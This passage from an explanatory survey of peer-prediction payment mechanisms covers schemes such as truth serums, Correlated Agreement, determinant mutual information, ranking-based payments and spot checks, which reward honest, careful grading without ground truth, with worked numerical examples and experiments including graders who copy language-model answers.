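Karger and colleagues tried an even simpler approach in 2021, with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. They told one group that it would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a panel with a strong record. This group was more accurate than people paid a flat fee, and not significantly less accurate than people scored on the real outcomes. But the participants probably trusted the panel to know more than they did, so predicting its forecasts was much like predicting the truth. Lehmann warns that the method may work less well when people predict others no more skilled than themselves, as peer graders would.

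### The cost of a second question

If the requester with three thousand verdicts used the truth serum, she would also have to collect three thousand forecasts. On a five-point scale, each forecast would require four percentages, since the fifth follows from the others. Some graders would find this too hard and enter equal shares or a random guess. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* argues that such forecasts only push the result towards the majority's answer. That may be tolerable when choosing an answer, but the graders still lose time they could have spent reading.

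The forecasts give graders another way to manipulate the result. Someone who wants an essay to pass can forecast that few others will approve it, which makes approval look surprisingly popular. Prelec and his co-authors suggest discouraging this with truth-serum payments, but those work only if graders understand them or trust the organiser's assurance.

The assurance may also be false, because honesty is best only if the other graders are honest and the assumptions about their beliefs hold. Lehmann cites a study in which energy experts forecast price changes by choosing from a set of ranges. For oil prices in Australia, the truth serum gave high positive scores to forecasts of an 11 to 25 percent rise and of a rise above 50 percent, but a negative score to the range in between. An expert who expected a 40 percent rise would have scored higher by choosing either neighbouring range.

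Lehmann concluded in 2024 that he could not yet recommend these payments for science, policy or business. They have to work better than simply asking people, which often works well when honesty takes little effort. Careful grading takes more effort, so the payments could be more useful there. The peer-betting experiment gives some support for this, but its participants chose between boxes of marbles rather than reading essays.

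## Using many tasks to subtract agreement by chance

An organiser with many similar essays can correct for chance agreement without asking graders what others will say. Matches between two graders' reports on different essays are coincidences, so she can measure how often they occur and subtract that rate from the rate at which the graders match on the same essay.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) turned this idea into a payment for yes-or-no judgements. The simplest form needs two graders and three essays. Both graders read the first essay, only grader 1 reads the second, and only grader 2 reads the third. The organiser gives each grader one point if their reports on the first essay match, and subtracts one point if grader 1's report on the second essay matches grader 2's report on the third. The graders don't know which essay they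 share.

In the running example, the average payments are:

| What the graders do | Match on the shared essay | Match across different essays | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read and report honestly | 0.625 | 0.545 | 0.08 |
| Both always report "high" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both report "high" at random 65% of the time | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0 |
| Both read but swap the labels | 0.625 | 0.545 | 0.08 |
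| One is honest, the other swaps the labels | 0.375 | 0.455 | −0.08 |

The penalty also removes the reason to lie after seeing "low". If a grader who saw "low" reports "high", she matches an honest partner on the same essay with probability 0.54, but she matches a report on some other essay with probability 0.65. Her report is as likely to count towards the penalty as towards the bonus, so reporting "high" is worth 0.54 − 0.65 = −0.11 to her, and reporting "low" is worth 0.46 − 0.35 = 0.11.

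Everybody reporting "high" is still an equilibrium, but the graders earn nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that reading carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any grader a higher reward. This holds even if graders differ in ability or use different strategies on different essays. They point out that the robust version of the truth serum lacks this property, because graders who all give the same report on every essay earn the highest possible reward.

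Graders earn as much when they all swap the labels as when they all report honestly. But Dasgupta and Ghosh show that careful, honest grading is essentially the only equilibrium if each essay has even a slight chance of having a trusted grader who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. This holds even if the organiser doesn't know who the trusted graders are.

Their model assumes that graders who make an effort are right at least half the time, so it doesn't cover cases where most graders make the same mistake. Suppose 35 percent of all reports are "low", and a student spots an error that only one classmate in ten would notice. Her expected reward is 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25 if she reports the error and 0.25 if she keeps quiet.

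The payment can also be fairly expensive. If reading an essay costs a grader ten cents and every essay serves once as the shared one, each point must be worth at least $1.25 to make reading worthwhile. A grader can then lose $1.25 on one payment. If the organiser adds $1.25 to every payment so that nobody owes her money, honest graders average $1.35 and graders who never read average $1.25.

### Which grades count as a match

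With more than two grades, the organiser has to decide which pairs of reports count as agreement. Suppose graders call 20 percent of essays poor, 30 percent fair and 50 percent good. Each cell below gives the probability that two honest graders report that pair of grades on the same essay, minus the probability that they report it on two different essays.

| | Second grader: poor | Second grader: fair | Second grader: good |
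|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: poor | 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 | 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 | 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08 |
| First grader: fair | 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 | 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01 | 0.12 − 0.15 = −0.03 |
| First grader: good | 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08 | 0.12 − 0.15 = −0.03 | 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 |

If only identical grades count, two honest graders average 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.11 = 0.18. A grader who reports "poor" whenever she sees "fair" averages 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.11 = 0.19 against an honest partner, so honesty isn't an equilibrium. If both graders do this, each averages 0.22.

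*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls this table of differences the *Delta matrix*. It shows that counting only identical grades works if one grader seeing a grade always makes the other grader less likely to see any different grade. This may hold for unrelated labels such as "dog" and "cat", but two graders often see neighbouring grades in the same work, as with "poor" and "fair" here. Shnayder and colleagues found that peer grades from a large online course platform did not meet the condition.

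The *Correlated Agreement mechanism* counts every pair of grades with a positive entry in the table as a match, so "poor" and "fair" match, but "fair" and "good" do not. The bonus and penalty work as before, and two honest graders score 0.22 on average, the sum of all the positive entries.

No other behaviour can earn more. Whatever strategies the graders choose, some pairs of signals lead to matching reports, and the graders' average payment is the sum of the entries for those pairs. If they randomise, some entries count only in part. The sum can't exceed the total of all the positive entries. A grader who doesn't read gives the same mix of reports in every row, and the entries in each column add up to zero, so her average payment is zero.

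Shnayder and colleagues call a payment *informed truthful* if no strategies pay more than honesty and honesty pays strictly more than reporting without looking. This is weaker than *strong truthfulness*, under which only a consistent relabelling can equal the honest payment. In the example, a grader who reports "poor" for every fair essay still averages 0.22, so she has a reason to separate good essays from the rest but none to distinguish poor from fair. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that such ties cannot occur if no two rows of the table, and no two columns, have the same pattern of positive and negative entries.

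The organiser needs to know only which entries are positive. If she doesn't know, she can estimate the signs from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues prove that, with enough tasks, estimating them lets dishonest graders gain at most a small amount. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) builds on the same payment to reward participants who jointly train a machine-learning model.

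### Paying more for rarer matches

The organiser can also drop the penalty and adjust the size of the bonus instead. The peer truth serum divides the bonus by the answer's popularity, but this rewards a lie in the three-grade example. A grader who has seen "fair" expects another grader to report "poor" with probability 0.08 / 0.30 = 0.27 and "fair" with probability 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. After dividing by popularity, her expected bonus is 1.33 for reporting "poor" and 1.11 for reporting "fair".

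*Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2016) keeps this simple form but measures an answer's popularity from reports on many similar tasks. When all graders judge alike, one measure that works is the square root of the share of essays on which two graders both give that answer. In the example, those shares are 0.10 for "poor", 0.10 for "fair" and 0.36 for "good". Dividing 1 by their square roots gives payments of 3.16, 3.16 and 1.67 for a match. A grader who has seen "fair" now expects 0.84 from reporting "poor", 1.05 from "fair" and 0.67 from "good".

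The square root works because, when graders judge alike and err independently, the probability that one says "poor" and the other "fair" is at most the geometric mean of the probabilities that both say "poor" and that both say "fair". Here that probability is 0.08 and the geometric mean is 0.10. Unlike Correlated Agreement, this payment gives graders a strict incentive to distinguish poor essays from fair ones.

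Graders can hold almost any beliefs about each other's ability, and the organiser doesn't have to know the underlying probabilities. But the assumption that graders judge alike suits surveys better than grading. Kamble and colleagues give the example of a survey that asks people whether they waited more than an hour at a government office, where each answer is a random sample of the same queue. They explain that when graders differ in taste or skill, no such payment works without further assumptions. Their own method for that case handles only two possible answers.

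They also tested whether workers on Mechanical Turk could understand the payment well enough to respond to it. Their method led to more truthful behaviour than an earlier one by Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings (p = 0.02). The test compared two payment formulas, so it doesn't show whether either works better than a flat fee.

### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, give a general explanation of why such payments work. They propose paying graders according to how much their reports reveal about each other. The measure must meet two conditions:

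- It is zero when the two graders' reports are independent.
- It never rises when a grader *garbles* her reports, meaning that she replaces each signal with another report by some fixed rule, which may involve chance.

Every dishonest strategy of this kind, including always saying "high" and merging two grades, is a garbling, so a grader can't gain by being dishonest.

The standard measure is Shannon's *mutual information*. It is the average, over all pairs of reports, of the logarithm of the pair's probability divided by the probability it would have if the reports were unrelated. In the running example, it is 0.015. This equals the difference between two average logarithmic scores under the original peer-prediction payment, −0.632 for honest graders and −0.647 for forecasting the overall 65 percent every time.

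Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment also fits the framework. Its measure is half the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the table of differences. For two grades, all four entries have absolute value 0.04, so the measure is 0.08.

If the number of tasks is very large, Kong and Schoenebeck's payments make honesty a dominant strategy, so a grader doesn't have to trust that others are honest. Honesty isn't a dominant strategy under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. An honest grader whose partner swaps the labels loses 0.08 on average and would do better to swap them too.

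Kong and Schoenebeck also prove that if the organiser has no prior knowledge of the signals, no truthful payment can reward honesty more than a consistent relabelling. A class that swaps "high" and "low" produces the same reports as an honest class for which those words have the opposite meaning.

The organiser sees only a sample of reports and doesn't know their true probabilities. She still needs a payment whose average equals the measure exactly, because the proof of honesty is about average payments. With a fixed number of tasks, the probability of any sequence of reports is a product of one probability per task, so the average payment is always a polynomial in those probabilities. Mutual information contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so no payment based on a fixed number of tasks can have exactly that average.

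### Determinant mutual information

In 2020, Yuqing Kong found a measure that avoids this difficulty, *determinant mutual information*. For two grades, the determinant of the table of report probabilities is

(both "high") × (both "low") − ("high", "low") × ("low", "high")

In the running example, the determinant is 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875 × 0.1875 = 0.04. The measure is its square, 0.0016. If the reports are independent, the two products are equal and the determinant is zero. A garbling multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. If a grader reports "high" for half the essays on which she saw "low", the determinant falls to 0.02 and the average payment falls by three quarters. Swapping the labels changes the sign of the determinant but not its square.

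Multiplying one estimate of the determinant by itself would be wrong on average, since random errors also become positive when squared. The organiser therefore makes two separate estimates and multiplies them. With four shared essays and two grades, she does this as follows:

1. She divides the essays into two batches of two.
2. A batch scores 1 if the graders agree on both essays and call one "high" and the other "low".
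3. It scores −1 if they disagree on both essays, in opposite directions, and 0 in all other cases.
4. She multiplies the two batch scores.

Each batch scores 0.08 on average, twice the determinant, so the product averages 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. This is four times the squared determinant, and the constant factor does not change the incentives.

But such a payment says very little about any one grader. Honest graders in the running example receive nothing 95 percent of the time, gain a point 2.8 percent of the time and lose one 2.1 percent of the time. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, derive a less noisy payment that doesn't depend on how the organiser forms the batches. It also uses four essays, and there are four possible pairs of reports:

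- It pays 8/3 if the graders agree on all four essays and call two "high" and two "low". It pays the same if they disagree on all four, twice in each direction.
- It takes away 4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of reports occurs once.
- It pays nothing in all other cases.

This payment has the smallest variance of all payments that use the same number of essays and have the same average. Even so, honest graders in the running example gain 8/3 about 4 percent of the time and lose 4/3 about 6 percent of the time, so they lose more often than they gain. The last column below shows how many separate payments an honest grader needs for their average payment to be twice its standard error.

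| | Honest average | Standard deviation | Payments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.08 | 0.69 | 300 |
| Determinant, two batches | 0.0064 | 0.22 | 4,700 |
| Determinant, least noisy | 0.0256 | 0.64 | 2,500 |

At four essays per payment, 2,500 payments require 10,000 shared essays. A single calculation using all the essays would need roughly 550 for the same precision, which is still far more than most pairs of students or workers will ever share.

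### How few tasks are enough

Aznag and colleagues also asked whether another measure could do better with so few tasks. They considered only measures that satisfy Kong and Schoenebeck's two conditions and that a payment can match exactly on average. With three or fewer shared tasks, the only such measure is always zero, so honest graders receive zero on average. For yes-or-no reports and four or five tasks, the only useful measures are determinant mutual information and its multiples. With six or more tasks, others exist.

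The proof for yes-or-no reports uses the determinant's sign. The average payment must be zero for independent reports, so it must contain the determinant as a factor. The determinant is positive on one side of independence and negative on the other, but the two conditions imply that the average payment is never negative, so the factor must appear twice. Each term of the squared determinant is a product of four probabilities, so four tasks are needed.

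The six-task example multiplies the squared determinant by a factor that grows when a grader uses one answer more often than the other. In the running example, where graders report "high" 65 percent of the time, this factor raises the average payment by 18 percent.

An organiser can sometimes use fewer tasks if the number isn't fixed in advance. With the four-essay payment, she can stop if the first three pairs of reports are identical, because the payment will be zero whatever comes next. Another method keeps giving essays to both graders until the first grader repeats her first report. It pays her a point if her partner's reports on those two essays match, and takes one away if the partner's reports on the first two essays match. With two grades, this takes three essays on average. In a faster version for longer scales, the payment rises with the number of essays. Aznag and colleagues note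 that a grader can exploit this by avoiding her first answer so that she is given more essays.

Aznag and colleagues left open what happens with longer scales. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026), circulated earlier as *The Algebraic Limits of Polynomial Information Measures*, answers much of that question. On a scale with n grades, a payment that satisfies the two conditions and isn't always zero on average needs at least 2n shared tasks, so a five-point scale needs at least ten. Determinant mutual information achieves this minimum. Kong developed part of the proof with GPT-5.5, and the proof checker Lean has verified the main results.

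If the two graders use scales of different lengths, no fixed number of tasks is enough. For example, when one person gives one to five stars and the other says only yes or no, any payment rule based on a fixed number of tasks must pay the person giving stars zero on average.

Longer scales also weaken the incentive. The determinant is zero when one row of the table is a mixture of the others, and tiny when a row is close to being one. For the poor, fair and good grades above, the determinant is 0.0002, and its square is about 1/34,000 of the highest possible value for three grades, so the payment hardly rewards the graders even though their reports have plenty in common.

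Kong offers a payment that uses four tasks and works with any grading scale, but it protects against fewer kinds of dishonesty. The average payment is the sum of the squared entries in the table of differences, so it is positive whenever the graders' reports are related. Graders can't gain by relabelling the grades, by ignoring the essay, or by randomly mixing the two, but they can gain by merging grades. In the three-grade example, an honest grader averages 0.031, while one who reports "poor" for every fair essay averages 0.039.

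These results assume that a grader applies the same reporting rule to each essay separately. A grader who has read the whole batch could instead choose her reports together. Rafael Frongillo showed in 2026 that this doesn't help her under determinant mutual information, provided that the other grader uses the same rule for every essay.

### Agreement on rankings

Simple agreement can work without correction if graders rank essays instead of rating them. In 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a payment in which a grader earns a point for each pair of essays that she and another grader put in the same order, and loses a point for each pair they put in opposite orders. This is a version of *Kendall's tau*, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are. If two graders rank five essays and disagree about two of the ten pairs, each earns 8 − 2 = 6 points.

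A bonus for matching fails with ratings because one answer is more popular than the others. When graders instead rank two essays they know nothing about beforehand, neither order is more popular. Suppose a grader in the running example saw "low" for essay A and "high" for essay B. She still thinks another grader probably saw "high" for A. But the probability that the other grader also saw B as better is 0.71 × 0.46 = 0.33, and the probability that they saw A as better is 0.54 × 0.29 = 0.15 (otherwise, they saw no difference). She expects agreement about twice as often as disagreement, so she does best to rank B first.

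Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is best when three conditions hold. Nobody has a reason to favour one essay over another before reading them, graders treat all essays alike, and, for any two different impressions, a grader is more likely to form the better one of the better essay than the other way round. Graders don't have to be equally accurate. The conditions hold in common models of ranking, including Thurstone's, in which a grader perceives each essay's quality with bell-curve noise, and the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order.

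The condition can fail if very large errors are too common. Chen and colleagues give an example with two items whose true costs are 0 and 2, and a grader who perceives costs of −5 and −4. The grader has the order right, with errors of 5 and 6. Swapping the two perceived costs would reverse the order and give errors of 4 and 7. Under one kind of noise with frequent extreme errors, the right order is about 12 percent less likely than the reverse. Chen and colleagues also prove that whenever this part of the condition fails, there is a situation in which no fixed scoring rule of this general type makes honesty an equilibrium. The condition also excludes low-effort signals, such as rankings of papers by their authors' institutions.

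The guarantee is unusually strong because it also covers graders who care about more than their average payment. If the others are honest, an honest grader is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. Honesty is therefore best even for a worker who dislikes risk or a student who needs a certain mark to pass. To prove this, Chen and colleagues start with a dishonest ranking and repeatedly swap neighbouring essays in the wrong order. Each swap changes the order of only one pair, and other graders are more likely to agree with the corrected order.

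This guarantee applies to a single grader deciding whether to lie when the others are honest. But graders could also coordinate. If they all listed the essays in order of submission number, they would agree on every pair. Chen and colleagues suggest giving each grader the essays in a different random order and under different labels, so the graders have no common order to copy. Honesty then earns a higher reward than any other joint strategy, except that everyone reversing their rankings earns the same.

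Graders don't all have to rank every essay, but the organiser can pay for a comparison only if another grader might make it too. When graders rank different sets of essays, she must compare each grader with one randomly chosen peer instead of adding up the scores from all peers. Otherwise an honest ranking can be more likely than a dishonest one to get the lowest score. The method also works for lists of the best k essays, and for tiers such as "accept", "borderline" and "reject" if the organiser fixes the size of each tier.

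Chen and colleagues tested the payment on simulated groups of 25 graders who ranked 30 items. As the theory predicts, honest graders were more likely to reach any given score than graders who submitted random rankings. The payment also responded more strongly to a grader's accuracy than the alternative payments they tested did. But they simulated the data with Thurstone's model and the Mallows model, which satisfy the condition by design.

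They also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which they assumed were honest. The real rankings generally scored higher than random ones, though not at every point in the distribution. When the researchers scrambled one person's ranking by swapping neighbouring items, that person's average score fell as the number of swaps rose, even though tastes in sushi differ and the condition may not hold. None of these people had ranked the sushi for this payment, so the test doesn't show whether it would make graders more honest or careful.

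## Uninformative agreement, cheap signals and spot checks

Payments that make honesty an equilibrium usually have uninformative equilibria too. In the running example, under the original logarithmic payment, a grader whose partner always says "high" does best to say "high" as well, and neither needs to read anything. Each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, while two honest graders average −0.63. With the earlier scaling, which covers ten cents' worth of reading, always saying "high" earns $3.75 per report and honest work earns $2.54. Always saying "low" is also an equilibrium, but it earns only $1.98.

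If the payment subtracts chance agreement, graders who all ignore the item earn zero on average. Ignoring it is still an equilibrium, because a grader whose partner ignores the item averages zero whatever she does. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that with two possible reports, this holds for every uninformative combination of strategies.

### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

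Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, adjust the original payment so that honesty earns more than every other equilibrium. They first choose a scoring rule that makes honesty earn more than the other equilibria in which reports depend on the item. They then use the reports of all the other graders to change the payment so that honesty also earns more than the uninformative equilibria.

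For example, a mechanism can penalize unanimity. Suppose ten graders judge an item, and each loses half a point whenever the other nine all give the same report. No grader can affect her own penalty, so her best report doesn't change. If everyone always says "high", each grader's score falls from −0.34 to −0.84. If everyone is honest, the other nine all agree only about 12 percent of the time, so the average score falls from −0.63 to −0.69.

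The guarantee holds only when there are two possible reports and the organiser knows the common prior. It also requires that "high" and "low" are not equally common, since otherwise a group that swapped the labels would look just like an honest one. Even then, the higher payment helps only if graders realise that honesty pays best and expect the others to realise it too.

### The "Trick or Treat" experiment

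In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested which equilibrium people choose. Workers on Mechanical Turk played children collecting sweets on Halloween. In each round, the game picked one of two houses with equal probability and gave each player a sweet from it. One house gave M&M's 20 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, and the rest of the sweets were gummy bears. The players knew these odds but not which house they were at. Each told a clown which sweet they had received, and the clown paid them by comparing their claims. Groups played 20 or 30 rounds without talking to each other, but saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Everyone received $1 plus their average reward per round.

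The researchers used four payment rules from Jurca and Faltings, under all of which honesty is an equilibrium, and a flat payment for comparison.

| Payment | Players per game | Honest average | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 3 | $0.91 | All claimed M&M's in about 46% of games; all honest in about 5% |
| Matching pays $1.50 for either sweet | 3 | $0.98 | All claimed gummy bears in 36% of games; all honest in under 4% |
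| Identical claims are not an equilibrium | 4 | $0.90 | No game reached the honest equilibrium |
| Identical claims pay only $0.15 | 4 | $0.50 | No game reached the honest equilibrium |
| Flat $0.90 | 1 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

Under the first rule, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout and another third switched to that claim during the game. Under the second rule, neither sweet paid more, but players settled on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Some said afterwards that they had done this deliberately.

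The fourth rule is the closest to what Kong and colleagues later proposed, because it pays much more for honesty than for identical claims. It stopped players from all making the same claim, but they didn't become honest. They averaged $0.57, more than honesty would have paid. Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium under this rule, but players can earn more outside equilibrium. If three players claim M&M's and one claims gummy bears, the three earn $1.50 each and the fourth earns $0.10. This isn't an equilibrium, because the fourth player would earn slightly more by switching, but the group earns more than twice as much as an honest one.

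Lehmann concludes that the payments made things worse by giving people a reason to coordinate on lies when many would have told the truth without them. The experiment's design limits how far this conclusion generalises. Honesty took no effort because players only had to repeat what they saw on the screen, whereas grading an essay takes work that a flat payment gives nobody a reason to do. The players on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the payment wasn't the only difference. Kong and colleagues add that the players saw the payoffs but nobody told them about the honest equilibrium, whereas a real organiser would encourage honesty. The instructions stressed that players could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check. Small groups that play together for 20 rounds also have a much better chance to coordinate than students who each mark a few anonymous essays.

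### Coordinating on a cheap signal

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) raises a stronger objection, which also applies to payment schemes that give nothing for repeating the same answer on every essay. Graders can see an essay's length, layout or grammatical errors at a glance. Such a *cheap signal* varies from essay to essay, so agreement on it doesn't look like chance.

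Suppose two graders report "high" whenever an essay is longer than the median. Their reports always match on the same essay and match half the time on different essays. The payment that subtracts chance agreement gives them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each, compared with 0.08 for honest reading in the running example. With two possible reports, 0.5 is the highest average this payment can give. Any feature that divides the essays evenly pays more than honest reading if the graders agree on it more than 58 percent of the time. If length is unrelated to quality, a grader who reads carefully while her partner goes by length earns nothing.

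Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no payment based only on reports can avoid this problem in every setting, unless the organiser already knows what pattern of reports to expect. Suppose one class reports quality, another reports length, and the two patterns of reports are identical. The organiser must pay both classes the same, but the class that reported length didn't have to read the work. If graders can choose between these two signals, they all do better by choosing length.

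The proof shows only that every such payment fails in some setting. Honest grading can still be the best strategy if graders agree on quality so much more than on any superficial feature that the extra pay makes up for the effort of reading. Graders who rely on a superficial feature must also choose the same one. This is easy if one is obvious or if they can talk, but harder if some go by length and others by grammar.

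### Checking a share of reports

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose a simpler payment that doesn't compare graders with each other. The organiser runs a *spot check* on a random share of reports, comparing each with a trusted evaluation. The organiser pays those graders according to whether their reports match it, and pays a flat amount for all other reports.

Suppose reading costs a grader 1 and matching the trusted evaluation earns a bonus of 10. A careful grader matches it with probability 0.85, and one who guesses matches it with probability 0.5. If the organiser checks a share p of reports, careful grading earns an average of 8.5p − 1 from the checks and guessing earns 5p. The flat payment is the same in both cases. Careful grading is therefore worthwhile if

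8.5p − 1 ≥ 5p, so p ≥ 1 / 3.5 = 0.286

The organiser must check at least 29 percent of reports. Careful, honest grading is then a dominant strategy, because nobody's payment depends on what other graders do.

The organiser must check more reports when the cheap signal is more accurate. If going by length matches the trusted evaluation 70 percent of the time, she must check 67 percent of reports, and if it matches 75 percent of the time, she must check all of them. The size of the bonus matters just as much. A bonus of 100 would reduce the share she must check from the original 29 percent to 2.9 percent.

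One might expect that paying for agreement on the unchecked reports would reduce the number of checks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove the opposite for all the peer payments they consider, if the aim is to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. To see why, suppose half the essays are good and the organiser replaces the flat payment with ten times the chance-correcting payment. Two careful graders agree on 74.5 percent of essays, so each earns 10 × (0.745 − 0.5) = 2.45 per unchecked report. If they both go by length, they earn 5. For honesty to pay more overall,

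8.5p + 2.45(1 − p) − 1 ≥ 5, so p ≥ 0.59

She now has to check 59 percent of reports instead of 29, because the peer payment rewards graders for coordinating on length and the checks have to outweigh that reward. But if she could rely on graders to be honest whenever they expect the others to be, she would need no checks, since honest reading is already an equilibrium. The disagreement about peer payments is largely about whether graders will coordinate on something other than honest reading.

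### Replies to the objection

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, argue that this comparison depends on restrictive assumptions. It fixes the size of the bonus, although a larger bonus can replace checks. A firm with money to spend can raise the bonus, but a teacher can give only so many marks for peer grading. The comparison also assumes that the organiser pays for each report separately. Xu and colleagues prefer tournaments, which rank graders by total score and pay by rank, because they can motivate the same effort for less money. They acknowledge that a tournament may tempt graders to make riskier reports in the hope of a top prize.

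Xu and colleagues' main criticism is that the theorem assumes a cheap signal that pays better than honest grading even when reading takes no effort, so it is unsurprising that peer payments don't help. They still regard the objection as potentially very strong, because cheap signals are common in practice. People who rate a language model's answers, for example, can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true.

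To compare the two approaches, they calculate how many spot checks would motivate graders as well as a given peer payment does. In one simulation, 50 graders each judged 50 of 500 items, and the organiser wanted them to make 60 percent of the maximum effort. Correlated Agreement motivated them about as well as checking slightly under half the items. Output agreement and the peer truth serum did better than checking 60 percent. The equivalent spot-check rates were much lower when graders made little effort, because each grader's score then depended on comparisons with careless reports. But the simulated graders who made no effort guessed at random, independently of each other, so the simulation left out the cheap signals that worried Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown.

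### Making checks go further

*Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes a classroom system in which a teaching assistant regrades selected assignments and marks the students' reviews of them on a ten-point scale. The system normally assigns the checks at random, but assistants can add others, for example where reviewers disagree.

*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) calculates how often to check each kind of report. Suppose 80 percent of essays are good, students and assistants judge them correctly 90 percent of the time, and the reward for matching the assistant is worth 25 times the effort of reading. Students receive nothing for unchecked reports. If the organiser checks all reports at the same rate, that rate must be 50 percent, because a lazy student who always says "high" matches the assistant 74 percent of the time.

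The organiser can make always saying "high" less attractive by checking "low" reports more often, since only checked reports can earn the reward. The formula gives checking rates of 10 percent for "high" reports and 29 percent for "low" reports. With three students per essay, the assistant has to grade 18 percent of essays instead of 50 percent. When one student's "low" report leads to a check, the organiser must often ignore the assistant's grade when rewarding students who said "high" about the same essay. Using the grade for everyone would bring back part of the reward for always saying "high", and the assistant would have to grade more essays overall.

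These methods still require more checks as the number of essays grows. In 2016, de Alfaro and colleagues proposed a hierarchy in which the instructor checks the top level of graders and each level checks the one below. This needs only a fixed number of trusted evaluations, but graders must know their level, and those lower down face less accurate checks.

Goel and Faltings (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, solve both problems by allowing for the checker's own errors:

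1. A trusted expert answers a small set of tasks.
2. A few workers each receive those tasks mixed with new ones. The organiser compares their answers with the expert's, estimates their accuracy and pays them.
3. Their answers to the new tasks serve as the check on a larger group of workers, who also receive further new tasks.
4. The organiser repeats this until she has enough answers to every task.

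Suppose the organiser has estimated that an earlier worker is right 90 percent of the time, and a new worker agrees with him on 74 percent of the tasks they share. If the new worker's accuracy is x, the two should agree on a fraction 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) of those tasks, and setting this equal to 0.74 gives x = 0.8. If the earlier worker had been right only 60 percent of the time, the two would have agreed on 56 percent of tasks, and the organiser would still have calculated 0.8. A worker's expected payment therefore doesn't depend on who checks her.

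For yes-or-no tasks, the payment is a constant times (A + B − 1), where A is the worker's accuracy on "yes" tasks and B is her accuracy on "no" tasks. The worker in the example earns 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 times the constant. Someone who always says "yes" earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and someone with the same ability as the worker who swaps the answers earns −0.6 times the constant. Honesty is a dominant strategy if workers can do better than chance, share enough tasks with their checkers and treat all the tasks in a batch alike.

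In simulations, 30 expert answers, given to five workers, were enough to start a chain that reached groups of 25, 125 and 625 more. Honest workers earned the most even when many others guessed or swapped their answers. In a preliminary trial on Mechanical Turk, workers spent more time on hard language questions and answered them more accurately under this payment scheme. The chain cannot grow if none of the first workers read their tasks, because their answers are useless for checking anyone else. Workers who base their answers on an irrelevant feature such as length earn nothing when the organiser compares them with the expert or with honest workers.

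### Graders who consult the same language model

The chain also relies on workers making independent errors, but their errors may not be independent if they use the same language model. Suppose two workers copy a model that is right 80 percent of the time, and the organiser uses one to check the other. They agree on every task, so she solves 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 1 and gets an impossible accuracy of 133 percent. If she paid on that basis, the checked worker would receive 1.67 times the constant, nearly three times as much as an honest worker with the same true accuracy.

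*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's answers as a cheap signal that the requester can also obtain. The requester has a model label the items, then applies Correlated Agreement separately to the items that received each label. Suppose the model labels two essays "high". Two graders who copied those labels get a bonus for matching on the first essay, but they get an equal penalty because one grader's report on the first essay also matches the other's report on the second. Graders earn money only for agreement that the model's labels don't explain, so honest graders also earn nothing for judgements that the model would have made.

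The cancellation is incomplete if graders use a different model from the requester's, or if the same model answers differently when asked again. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used one dataset in which Mechanical Turk workers had labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, and another in which people had compared pairs of language model answers to 10,461 prompts. Some correlation among model answers usually remained after the adjustment. But if the requester used the same model as the cheaters, human labellers' answers still had more in common with each other than with the model's.

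This is enough to discourage workers from copying a model's answers on some or all tasks. It doesn't rule out more complicated strategies, such as reading the item and combining one's own judgement with the model's. The result also depends on people agreeing about something that models miss. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may miss less of what people agree on.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, averaged over different mixtures of cheaters. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

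| Data | Output agreement | Dawid and Skene | Correlated Agreement | Adjusted for the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
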